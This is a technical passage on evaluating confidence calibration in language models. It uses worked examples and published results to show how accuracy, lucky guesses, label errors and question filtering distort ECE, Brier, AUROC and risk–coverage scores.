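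Repeated sampling works without access to the model's probabilities. PassUntil, one method that Berti and colleagues list, generates answers to a problem until one is correct. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts then gets a measurable success rate instead of a zero, but measuring it takes about 1,000 attempts per problem. The method suits programming and calculation problems, because a computer can check the answers. It would be useless on a four-option test, where a blind guesser needs only four attempts on average.

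## Calibration scores when nearly every answer is right or wrong

A model's ECE and Brier score can improve a great deal while its confidence stays the same, because both measures compare confidence with results. When nearly all answers are right, or nearly all are wrong, accuracy can determine most of the score.

### The same confidence at three accuracies

Suppose models A, B and C each state 90% confidence in every answer. A user who saw only the confidence couldn't tell them apart, but their calibration scores are very different.

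| Model | Accuracy | ECE, always stating 90% | Brier, always stating 90% | ECE, always stating own accuracy | Brier, always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 0.63 | 0.594 | 0 | 0.197 |
| B | 65% | 0.25 | 0.290 | 0 | 0.228 |
| C | 99% | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.010 |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the formulas for this case. If a model has accuracy $a$ and states the same confidence $q$ every time, then

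$$\text{ECE}=|a-q|,\qquad \text{Brier}=a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2$$

For any constant confidence above 50%, the Brier score falls as accuracy rises. At exactly 50% it is 0.25 whatever the accuracy, and below 50% it rises with accuracy. If the three models always stated 10% confidence, A would have the best Brier score (0.226) and C the worst (0.802). Stating high confidence therefore earns a better Brier score on easy tests, while stating low confidence does so on hard ones.

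In the last two columns, each model's confidence in every answer equals its overall accuracy, as with Grimbly's flat model, so ECE is zero but the confidence scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Model C's two errors can add at most 0.01 to its Brier score, however confident it is in them. If C states 100% confidence in its 198 right answers and 90% in its two errors, a user can find both errors by their lower confidence, and C's Brier score is 0.008. If C instead states 90% for the right answers and 100% for the errors, its confidence is misleading, and its score is 0.020. These two scores differ by only 0.012, much less than the 0.27 difference between B and C when both always state 90%.

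Yang and colleagues also looked for this effect in real models by comparing pairs, such as a small and a large version of the same model, on five datasets. Over 40 comparisons, the correlation between the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE was −0.67, so the more accurate model usually looked better calibrated, especially when its lead in accuracy was large. This correlation might arise because more accurate models really are better at judging their answers, but many of the apparent advantages shrank when Yang and colleagues compared the models at equal accuracy.

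### A baseline for the Brier score

Always stating one's own accuracy gives a natural baseline for the Brier score. The formula for constant confidence can also be written as

$$\text{Brier}=a(1-a)+(a-q)^2$$

When $q=a$, the second term is zero and the score is $a(1-a)$. A model gets this baseline score if its confidence in every answer equals its overall accuracy, so its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The product $a(1-a)$, which also appears in the standard error of accuracy, is at most 0.25 and is close to zero when $a$ is near 0 or 1.

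A Brier score means little without this baseline. A score of 0.15 would be good for model B, whose baseline is 0.228, but very poor for model C, whose baseline is 0.010. When C always states 90%, it scores 0.018, which is close to a perfect 0 but nearly twice the 0.010 it would get by always stating 99%.

On ConfidenceBench, whose questions have four options, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline for every model, a random guesser who always states 25% and so has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. But model B would also do worse than the guesser if it always stated 65%, even though its confidence would match its accuracy and it would get more than twice as many answers right. The table instead compares the five models, the two leaders and the human volunteer with their own baselines.

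| Test-taker | Accuracy | Brier score | Own baseline | Score as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 100% |
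| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 103% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 148% |

Of the five models that scored worse than the random guesser, two beat their own baselines and two were about level with them. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was far worse than its baseline, mainly because it often stated confidence of 80% or more on questions it got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for first place at 0.103, but Gemini's score came more from accuracy and Claude's more from confidence that varied with whether it was right. That difference is uncertain because it comes from three runs of only 200 questions.

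A perfect Brier score of zero isn't a realistic target on this test either. ffrench-Constant and colleagues designed 50 of the questions to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. If a model answered the other 150 correctly with full confidence and guessed on these 50 with a stated confidence of 25%, its expected Brier score would be 0.047 and its expected accuracy 81%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy was slightly higher, so it must have answered more than a quarter of the unknowable questions correctly, through luck or clues in the options.

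### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

Accuracy would distort these scores less if models lowered their confidence enough on hard questions. People generally don't lower theirs enough, and they tend to be underconfident on easy questions, a pattern psychologists have known about since the 1970s and call the hard-easy effect.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same effect in language models. They asked eleven models for verbalised confidence on six sets of questions. Across all the sets, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, but the direction of the error depended on the set. GPT-4o got 36% of law-school logic puzzles right and had an average confidence of 86%. On school science questions, it got 97% right and had an average confidence of 92%. Its accuracy was 61 points higher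 on the science questions but its confidence was only six points higher, so its ECE was 0.05 on those questions, compared with 0.50 on the puzzles.

Ten of the eleven models were underconfident on both of the easiest sets, science and reading comprehension. OpenAI's o3 got 97.7% of the reading questions right but had an average confidence of 75.6%, for an ECE of 0.22. A nearly perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee a low ECE, because a model's confidence can be well below its accuracy.

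These sets differ in more than difficulty. The logic puzzles and the science questions test different skills, and only 86 puzzles were left after Michael and colleagues removed the questions that at least one model had failed to answer in a readable form. They therefore built one of the six sets, LifeEval, to vary the difficulty without changing the task.

A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, and asks how old the person will be at death. The model names an age and states the probability that the true age is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of it. US government life tables give the chance of dying at each age, so Michael and colleagues could calculate the correct probability for every answer. If the model guesses age $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, for a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $x$, that probability is

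$$P=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(x,s)\,q_i(s)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. The narrower the margin, the harder the question.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the questions got easier, but by only 46 points, while the true probability rose by 82.

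| Models | Average true probability | Average confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |

For a model that guesses ages well, the slope in the last column is about 0 if confidence fully follows difficulty and about 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%, so it is close to a real example of the constant-confidence models in the first table.

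### How much of the effect is regression to the mean?

Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect is regression to the mean. A model judges its chance of being right imperfectly, so its confidence varies less than its real chance does. For this reason, even a perfectly calibrated model can show the effect.

Suppose half the questions on a test are hard, with a 30% chance of a right answer, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. The model classifies questions of each kind correctly 75% of the time. Among the questions it classifies as hard, 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90% = 45% of its answers are right. Among those it classifies as easy, 75% are right. If it states 45% confidence on the first group and 75% on the second, it is perfectly calibrated. But if an evaluator sorts the questions by their real difficulty, the model's average confidence is 52.5% on the hard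 ones and 67.5% on the easy ones, so it appears overconfident by 22.5 points on hard questions and underconfident by 22.5 points on easy ones.

Luck can add to the effect when evaluators judge difficulty from the model's own results. Some questions then count as hard only because the model happened to miss them, and its confidence on those questions looks too high.

LifeEval rules out this second problem, because the life tables determine both the difficulty and the true probability. It also makes the first less likely, since the model is given the age, sex and margin, which together with the life tables are enough to set its confidence correctly.

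LifeEval can't show why a model reports middling confidence when nearly all its answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The model might lack information about how widely ages at death vary, which would make middling confidence reasonable. It might also avoid extreme numbers or favor a few familiar ones. Of the chat models' confidences, 91% were multiples of five. LifeEval also can't show how much of the effect on the logic and science questions comes from difficulty the models couldn't detect.

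Regression to the mean also can't fully explain the chat models' results. By itself, it would leave average confidence equal to average accuracy, as in the example, but the chat models' average confidence was 14 points above their average accuracy.

The life tables are public, and some models seem to have memorized them. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to search the models' written reasoning for specific table values. It found strong evidence of these values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. This weakens the comparison between reasoning and chat models, because three of the five reasoning models may have done well partly from memory. Claude Sonnet 3.7's result is easier to interpret because the search found no sign of the tables in 692 of its 751 answers. Its slope on those answers was still only 0.18.

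### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test with calibration scores for models that got nearly every answer wrong. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, and the organisers sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models failed it. For a multiple-choice question, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that there were more than 70,000 attempts to write such questions, about 13,000 of which met this standard.

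The test's calibration score is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, a variant of ECE. It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. It is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups.

If every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero in every group, so the gap between confidence and accuracy equals the confidence. ECE then equals average confidence, and the RMS error is the same or somewhat higher. The models were close to this point at launch. GPT-4o got 2.7% right, and its calibration error of 89% mostly reflects its high stated confidence.

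Accuracies have risen a lot since then. The table combines launch results from Phan and colleagues with results from two other sources. Two later results come from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), who published them in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Scale Labs' leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam*, last updated in September 2026 or later, provides its top three entries.

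| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (launch) | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (launch) | 4.6% | 88% | 93% |
| o1 (launch) | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Leaderboard, first | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| Leaderboard, second | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| Leaderboard, third | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |

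The last column adds accuracy and calibration error. It is a rough upper limit on the model's average confidence, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error. The first model on the leaderboard has less than half of GPT-4o's calibration error, but the two models' sums are almost equal. The first model could have reached its calibration error of 39% by answering more questions correctly than GPT-4o while stating about the same confidence.

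The second and third models have practically equal accuracies, so accuracy can't explain the difference between their calibration errors, which are 20% and 51%. The second model's average confidence can't be much above 67%, which is probably lower than that of most of the launch models.

Choosing questions that models fail distorts the calibration score. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If an evaluator keeps only the 200 questions the model got wrong, its accuracy on them is zero and its expected calibration error is 0.80. Different models often make the same mistakes, so the filter probably also affected models that the organisers did not use to filter the questions.

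Phan and colleagues argue that models should recognise when a question exceeds their abilities. That is fair, since many of the questions are visibly at graduate level or beyond. But nothing in a question shows that the organisers chose it because similar models had failed it. The launch results are good evidence that the models stated high confidence in wrong answers, but they don't reliably show how often the models would do so on unfiltered questions. The models' confidence on the tens of thousands of rejected attempts would help to estimate that rate.

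A low calibration error on this test wouldn't necessarily be reassuring either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could invent every answer and still have an error of zero by stating 0% confidence each time. A model that was always right but stated 0% confidence would have an error of 100%.

Correcting an answer key creates a natural experiment because it changes accuracy without changing the model. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revised 1,143 of the 2,500 questions and compared seven models' results before and after on the questions without images. Accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points and calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 33% to 43% and calibration error fell from 45% to 36%. Average confidence over the full set barely changed.

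Zhai and colleagues say that the corrected test gives more reliable confidence estimates. It does give a better measurement, since a model shouldn't lose points for being confident in a right answer that the key marks wrong. But the models were no better at judging their answers than before. Conversely, a model would probably have a higher calibration error on HLE-Rolling, an updated version of the test in which the organisers replaced some easy questions with harder ones, even if its confidence stayed the same.

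### Saturated accuracy and saturated confidence

A model's confidence is saturated if it gives nearly every answer the top rating, however many it gets wrong. This can happen on a test of any difficulty, whereas accuracy saturates only on a test that is easy for the model.

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models got between 59% and 76% right. On average, they rated 91.7% of their readable answers at 95 or more, and two models never gave a rating below 50. Cacioli calls this a failure of validity rather than poor calibration, because rescaling the numbers can't fix it. The few lower ratings did carry some information, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68.

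If the same models had got 99% right with the same ratings, their ECE would have been close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in the study by Michael and colleagues show a similar effect. On a set of true-or-false questions, its average confidence was 99%, but it got 85% right, and its ECE was 0.15. On the logic puzzles, its average confidence was 98%, it got 97% right, and its ECE was 0.01. The two ECEs differed mostly because its accuracy differed.

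Müller, Popovič and colleagues warn about the same problem with token probabilities in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026). They found that training models to follow instructions often pushes nearly all the probability onto one option. ECE then depends mainly on accuracy, and it can be deceptively low if the model's narrow range of confidence happens to match its accuracy. ECE was higher on expert science questions than on MMLU, which they take as a sign that token probabilities become unreliable when a task needs several steps of reasoning. Lower accuracy with the same high confidence would explain at least part of that difference.

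Checking the spread of a model's confidence ratings can reveal saturation, but the check has to take accuracy into account. Cacioli's screening test rejects a model's confidence as uninformative if more than 95% of the ratings fall on the same side of 50. That was a sensible warning for models that got at least 24% of their answers wrong. Model C would fail the test even with ideal confidence, because 198 of its 200 answers should get a high rating.

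Harder questions can address saturated accuracy, but saturated confidence requires a different way of measuring confidence, which can cause new problems. When Cacioli replaced numerical confidence ratings with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the seven models fell below 5% accuracy, apparently because the new prompt disrupted their answers to the trivia questions. Müller and colleagues had more success measuring agreement among repeated answers, which stayed well calibrated on long scientific questions where verbalised confidence and token-based measures did not.

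## Detecting errors when successes are lucky or failures are few

AUROC seems to avoid the problems of ECE and the Brier score. It depends only on whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, so a model can't get a good score just by being accurate on an easy test. But it needs enough right and wrong answers to compare. It is also a fair test of self-knowledge only if right answers come from knowledge and wrong answers are real failures, which may not be true for models A and C.

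### Two questions decide model C's AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of right and wrong answers, so it is undefined if a model gets everything right or everything wrong. Model C's 198 right answers and two errors make 396 pairs, but every pair includes one of those two errors. If one error has the lowest confidence on the test and the other falls in the middle of the right answers, C's AUROC is 0.75. It would rise to 1 if the second error also had lower confidence than every right answer, and fall to 0.5 if it had higher confidence than all of them.

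The table gives the range in which each model's AUROC would fall 95% of the time if its confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were correct.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Pairs | AUROC with uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 146 | 7,884 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| B | 130 | 70 | 9,100 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| C | 198 | 2 | 396 | 0.11 to 0.89 |

An AUROC of 0.8 would be overwhelming evidence of error detection for B but much weaker evidence for C, where confidence scores unrelated to correctness would reach at least 0.8 about 8% of the time.

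Some researchers do not report AUROC when a model has too few right or wrong answers. In *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested models on 172 medical examination questions, each in Spanish and English. They reported AUROC only for models with at least five right and five wrong answers, and marked the others "not estimable". This excluded GPT-6 Luna, which made four errors in each language, and GPT-6 Sol, which made one. GPT-6 Sol gave 170 of its 171 right answers a probability of at least 0.90 and its only error a lower one. Its AUROC would therefore have been at least 0.994, but would have depended on a single wrong answer.

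Five correct answers and five errors are still very few. On a second set of 52 diagnostic cases, the small model Laya got five right, and its AUROC was 0.323, with a 95% interval from 0.031 to 0.729. That range includes both moderately good error detection and confidence that is almost always higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Clef made 12 errors on the English examination questions, and its interval ran from 0.641 to 0.915. Larger tests help because they usually contain more errors. Jev 1.13 had an AUROC of 0.904 on the Spanish questions, with an interval from 0.843 to 0.956. On 1,273 other medical questions, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports almost the same AUROC for it, 0.901, but a much narrower interval, from 0.880 to 0.920.

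In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two small models 100 photographs of food with four possible names for each, then repeated the test with the images blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded. Where a model made too few errors, Ferdous reported AUROC as missing, left it out of the averages, and warned that a missing value is not evidence of good calibration. The warning is right, because a missing AUROC doesn't show how confident the model would be on a question it got wrong.

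Ferdous reported AUROC for conditions with 99% accuracy, or one error in 100 images. For the model Qwen2-VL on undamaged images, confidence from token probabilities scored 0.92 (0.86 to 0.97), while verbalised confidence scored 0.49 (0.47 to 0.51). Ferdous treats the difference as statistically robust because the intervals don't overlap, but they come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed answers. These samples can repeat or omit the single error but can't include a different one, so the intervals reflect almost only the variation among the right answers. With a single error, confidence unrelated to correctness would score at least 0.92 about 9% of the time.

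Ferdous's conclusion may still be correct. Under severe glare, the model made 13 errors, and token probabilities again did better, scoring 0.91 to 0.69. The conditions with one error add little evidence, particularly because they all use the same 100 photographs and the model may have missed the same one each time.

*PARALLAX* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors (tools that flag statements a model has made up), applies two extra checks to every AUROC above 0.85. The lower end of the bootstrap interval must be at least 0.80, and the average AUROC after shuffling the right-or-wrong labels should be near 0.5. Ferdous's result from a single error would pass both checks. It would pass the second because shuffled labels give an average near 0.5 however few errors there are. The spread of the shuffled scores would reveal the problem, since for model C they would range from about 0.11 to 0.89.

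Many results have no confidence interval. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.773, 0.787 and 0.801 for three models on GSM8K. The models' accuracies correspond to 99, 48 and 94 errors, respectively. With 48 errors, an AUROC near 0.8 has an uncertainty of roughly ±0.05, so these scores don't establish how the three models rank.

### What luck does to a model that knows its limits

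Model A has plenty of right and wrong answers, but most of the right ones were probably lucky. Suppose the know-or-guess model is true, and that a model also knows exactly which answers it knows. It gives those high confidence and gives all its guesses the same low confidence. With accuracy $a$ and a share $K$ of answers known, a share $K/a$ of its right answers come from knowledge. Each of these has higher confidence than every wrong answer. The other right answers are lucky guesses, which tie with the wrong ones and count as half a win:

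$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{K}{a}+\frac12\Bigl(1-\frac{K}{a}\Bigr)=\frac12+\frac{K}{2a}$$

| Model | Right answers that come from knowledge | AUROC with perfect self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.55 |
| B | 82% | 0.91 |
| C | 99.7% | 0.998 |

Model A could score 0.55 even if its confidence perfectly reflected its limits, and most readers would take that score to mean its confidence is useless.

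*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) derives the same formula and calls the result the guessing ceiling. Althoubi compared this ceiling with the AUROC of sample agreement for eight models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Gemma-3-12B's AUROC was only 0.605 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Its accuracy was 38.6%, so about 53% of its right answers would have been lucky guesses, and its ceiling was 0.735. Luck explains much of the low AUROC but not all of it, because 0.605 is less than halfway from 0.5 to the ceiling.

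All 16 results were at least 0.094 below their ceilings. This only weakly supports the know-or-guess model, because real confidence signals can fall short of perfect for many other reasons.

Partial knowledge lowers the limit further. Suppose B always answers 30% of the questions correctly and guesses between two options on the rest. Its accuracy is still 65%, but even if its confidence matched its chance of being right on every question, its AUROC would be 0.73 instead of 0.91. If that chance were 65% on every question, its confidence would never vary and its AUROC would be 0.5. Althoubi therefore treats the ceiling as a safe upper limit, which is correct if the model's chance on every question is at least as good as a blind guess.

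Misconceptions break this condition. If B knew 130 answers and a tempting wrong option misled it on the other 70, it would make no lucky guesses, and it could score a perfect 1 by being even slightly less sure of those 70 than of the 130. Althoubi's own data suggest that models often don't guess blindly. On a four-option question, two blind guesses that are both wrong would agree a third of the time, but two wrong answers from the same Qwen3 model to the same GPQA-Diamond question agreed between 61% and 77% of the time. The models may have had misconceptions, or fixed habits such as preferring one position in the list. The formula is therefore better as a warning about low scores than as an exact correction for them.

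The effect of luck shrinks quickly as guesses become less likely to be right. A model with 27% accuracy and perfect self-knowledge would score 0.55 on a four-option test, 0.85 on a ten-option test and 1 on an open-ended test where a guess is never right. So a score of 0.55 on open-ended trivia questions is much better evidence of poor self-knowledge than the same score on a four-option test.

In Ferdous's most striking result, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on severely darkened photographs fell from 99% to 22%, and the AUROC of its token probabilities fell to 0.62, with an interval that included 0.5. Ferdous concludes that error detection failed where users would need it most, but this AUROC is weak evidence for that, because 22% is about what blind guessing would give and no confidence signal can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Better evidence is that average confidence fell by only 0.057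 while accuracy fell by 0.77. The other model, SmolVLM, fell to 42% accuracy, which allows an AUROC of up to 0.77 under the know-or-guess model. Its actual AUROC was 0.54, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.66, so lucky guesses don't fully explain its low AUROC.

### What label errors do to a perfect detector

Label errors put correct answers among those marked wrong, just as lucky guesses put answers without knowledge among those marked right. Suppose that one of model C's two errors is real and the other is a correct answer that the key marks wrong. A perfect error detector gives the real error the lowest confidence, so all 198 answers marked right rank above it. The detector has no basis for distinguishing the mislabelled answer from those 198, so on average half of them rank above it. The expected AUROC is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75, but in any particular case it could be anywhere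 from 0.5 to 1.

One formula covers both effects. Let $r$ be the share of answers marked right that really are successes, and $w$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are failures. If the false marks are unrelated to confidence, then on average

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}=\tfrac12+\bigl(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\bigr)(r+w-1)$$

For Model C, $r=1$ and $w=\tfrac12$, so a perfect detector scores 0.75. If lucky guesses count as false successes, then $r=K/a$ and $w=1$, which gives the formula for luck.

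A low rate of label errors reduces an error detector's score most when the model is almost always right. Suppose a test marks a random 1% of answers wrongly. If the model is really right 65% of the time, a perfect detector would still score about 0.99. If the model is right 99% of the time, half of its apparent errors would be correct answers, and the detector would score 0.75. Vendrow and colleagues found that label errors caused about 48% of the average model's apparent errors in their GSM8K sample, which would limit a perfect detector to about 0.76 if the label errors were unrelated to the model's confidence.

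A larger test doesn't solve this. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that random label noise biases AUROC however many answers there are, except for a detector that ranks answers at random. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) points out that marking errors lower the score of a more informative confidence measure more than that of a less informative one. Both results follow from the formula, in which every score moves towards 0.5 in proportion to its distance from 0.5, so good and mediocre detectors look more alike than they are. In the study by Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-30B's AUROC of 0.787 on GSM8K would correspond to 0.98 on correct labels if 40% of the 48 answers marked wrong were actually right.

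However, real label errors are often related to confidence. GPT-6 Sol's only error on the rheumatology examination concerned the best way to prevent hip fractures. The official answer, from the 2011–2012 examination, is physical activity, but GPT-6 Sol and several other models chose bisphosphonates (drugs that slow bone loss). Madrid-García and colleagues note that the official answer may not reflect current practice. GPT-6 Sol had less confidence in this answer than in almost any other, so its AUROC under the official key would be near-perfect. If its answer was right, that score would credit it with detecting an error it didn't make.

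Biased marking can favour one confidence measure over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes marking errors that are unrelated to confidence from those correlated with it. For example, if a marking program tends to reject long answers, a confidence measure that falls with length will seem good at finding errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared random label noise with noise from human disagreement and from a language model's marks, each affecting 15% of the labels. Random noise made detectors look worse than they were because it put false labels on easy examples. The other kinds of noise depended on the example, so a correction that assumes random noise wouldn't suit them.

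Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid label errors by generating tasks with a single long answer that a program can compute, such as the product of two matrices. They score each part of the answer separately, for more than 50,000 parts in total, which gives them many more chances to observe an error. However, they found that earlier mistakes lead to later ones, so the parts aren't independent and the effective sample size is smaller than the number of parts.

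### Abstention thresholds and hallucination detectors

A developer may use a test to choose a confidence threshold above which a model answers and below which it passes the question to a person. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, calculated how many accepted answers a developer needs to support a promise about their accuracy. If none of the accepted answers is wrong, a promise of 95% accuracy with 95% credibility requires 58 of them, and a promise of 99% accuracy requires 298. Model C was tested on only 200 questions, so its results can't support a 99% promise at any threshold, even one that excludes both of its errors.

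Brom and Weigang also tested the common practice of choosing the lowest threshold at which the observed accuracy meets the target. In 190 evaluations on data similar to those used to set the threshold, the accuracy guarantee failed in 147, because a threshold that only just meets the target often does so by luck. A stricter method, which requires statistical evidence that the accuracy exceeds the target, met the guarantee in all 190 but sent more questions to people.

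If a developer sets C's threshold high enough to exclude both apparent errors, and one is a label error whose confidence falls in the middle of the range for right answers, the model will decline to answer about half the questions it would have got right. With a threshold of 0.90 on the Spanish examination, Jev gave 130 answers and two were marked wrong, one of them on a disputed question about hip fractures. Counting that answer as correct would halve its error rate, from 1.5% to 0.8%.

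Testing on easy questions can also make a threshold look safe when it isn't. At the same threshold, Jev was right on only 11 of the 13 answers it gave to the diagnostic cases. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, set thresholds so that models would answer 90% of the questions about undamaged images. A compressed two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL was right on 98% of the answers it gave for these images. Under severe glare, it answered 65% of the questions and was right on only 82% of those. A compressed seven-billion-parameter version made no errors above its threshold in either condition, because it declined to answer more of the questions about difficult images.

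Luck causes a different problem for hallucination detectors. If evaluators label every right answer as truthful, they mislabel about 49 of model A's 54 right answers, which are made-up answers that happened to be right. A detector that correctly flags these guesses is then scored as raising about 49 false alarms. *DRIFT* (2026), another study of such detectors, tests them on three open-ended question sets and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set with ten options per question. It marks AUROCs based on very unbalanced numbers of right and wrong answers. These marks warn readers about scarce errors but not about lucky guesses, which affect only MMLU-Pro.

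Repeating questions with different options can help separate knowledge from luck. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser has about a one in ten million chance of getting a five-option question right ten times out of ten. Five repeats would be enough for model A, because its roughly 195 guesses would produce, on average, only 0.2 questions answered correctly all five times. This calculation assumes independent guesses, but Althoubi's results show that wrong answers often repeat. Shuffling the options counters a preference for certain positions, but a model that always chooses the longest option could still be lucky on the same question every time.

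### Do other measures avoid the problem?

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the area under the precision–recall curve alongside AUROC because hallucinations are often much rarer than correct answers. When the aim is to find errors, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that are flagged. Suppose flagging C's 22 least confident answers catches both errors. Recall is 100%, but precision is only 9% because 20 of the 22 flagged answers are right. AUROC would be at least 0.899, which doesn't show how many false alarms a user would have to check.

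With two errors, the precision–recall area is even less stable than AUROC. If the errors are the least confident answer and the 22nd, the usual estimate of the area (average precision) is 0.55. If the first error swaps places with the second-least confident answer, the area falls to 0.30, while AUROC changes by less than 0.003. Lucky guesses also limit precision. If a model flags exactly the answers it guessed on a four-option test, only 75% of the flagged answers will be wrong on average, regardless of how many questions it can answer without guessing. For model A, that is hardly better than flagging every answer, since 73% of its answers are wrong.

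A risk–coverage curve shows how a model's error rate changes as it answers more of the questions, starting with those where it is most confident. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, or AURC, where lower is better. AURC depends heavily on the model's accuracy, $a$. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the expected error rate is the same at every coverage, so AURC equals the overall error rate, $1-a$. If the model is more confident in every correct answer than in any wrong one, AURC is $(1-a)+a\ln a$.

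| Model | AURC with useless confidence | AURC with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

Model C has a better AURC than model B even though C's confidence is useless and B's ranking is perfect, so AURC should be reported with the error rate. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, the smaller compressed model had an average AURC of 0.048 and an error rate of 11.2%, while the larger one had an AURC of 0.008 and an error rate of 6.5%. The larger model's AURC was about 12% of what useless confidence would give, compared with 43% for the smaller model, so its advantage came from better confidence ranking as well as higher accuracy.

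The prediction rejection ratio places a model's ranking on a scale between random and perfect. Amit and colleagues found that it was almost perfectly correlated with AUROC, so it is unlikely to add much to AUROC. It also uses the same right-or-wrong marks, including those affected by lucky guesses and label errors.

The full risk–coverage curve is more useful than any of these single numbers. For C, it shows how little the ranking matters on this test, since even the worst possible ranking would put only two errors in the most confident half of its answers. For A, it can reveal self-knowledge that barely raises AUROC. If A is sure of just five answers and all five are right, its AUROC is only about 0.55, even though five answers picked at random from its 200 would all be right only about 0.1% of the time.

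## Comparing the confidence of models with different accuracy

Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, got 41.4% of 1,500 trivia questions right, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B got 71.7%. When Yang and colleagues asked both models to state their confidence in each answer, the small model's ECE was 0.328 and the large one's was 0.206. It is tempting to conclude that the large model knows better when it is right. That conclusion needs four premises:

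1. The difference between the scores is too large to be luck.
2. A model's score doesn't improve just because the model gets more answers right.
3. One model's errors are as easy to notice as the other's.
4. The score measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Luck is not a serious worry here, because each model gave hundreds of right and wrong answers. The other premises are doubtful. ECE and the Brier score vary with accuracy, and a model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC avoids both problems, but it still tends to be higher for more accurate models. Across 287 model-language combinations in Grimbly's study, AUROC rose by about 0.06 for every 10 points of accuracy. More accurate models may judge their answers better, or their errors may be easier to notice.

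### Matching right and wrong answers

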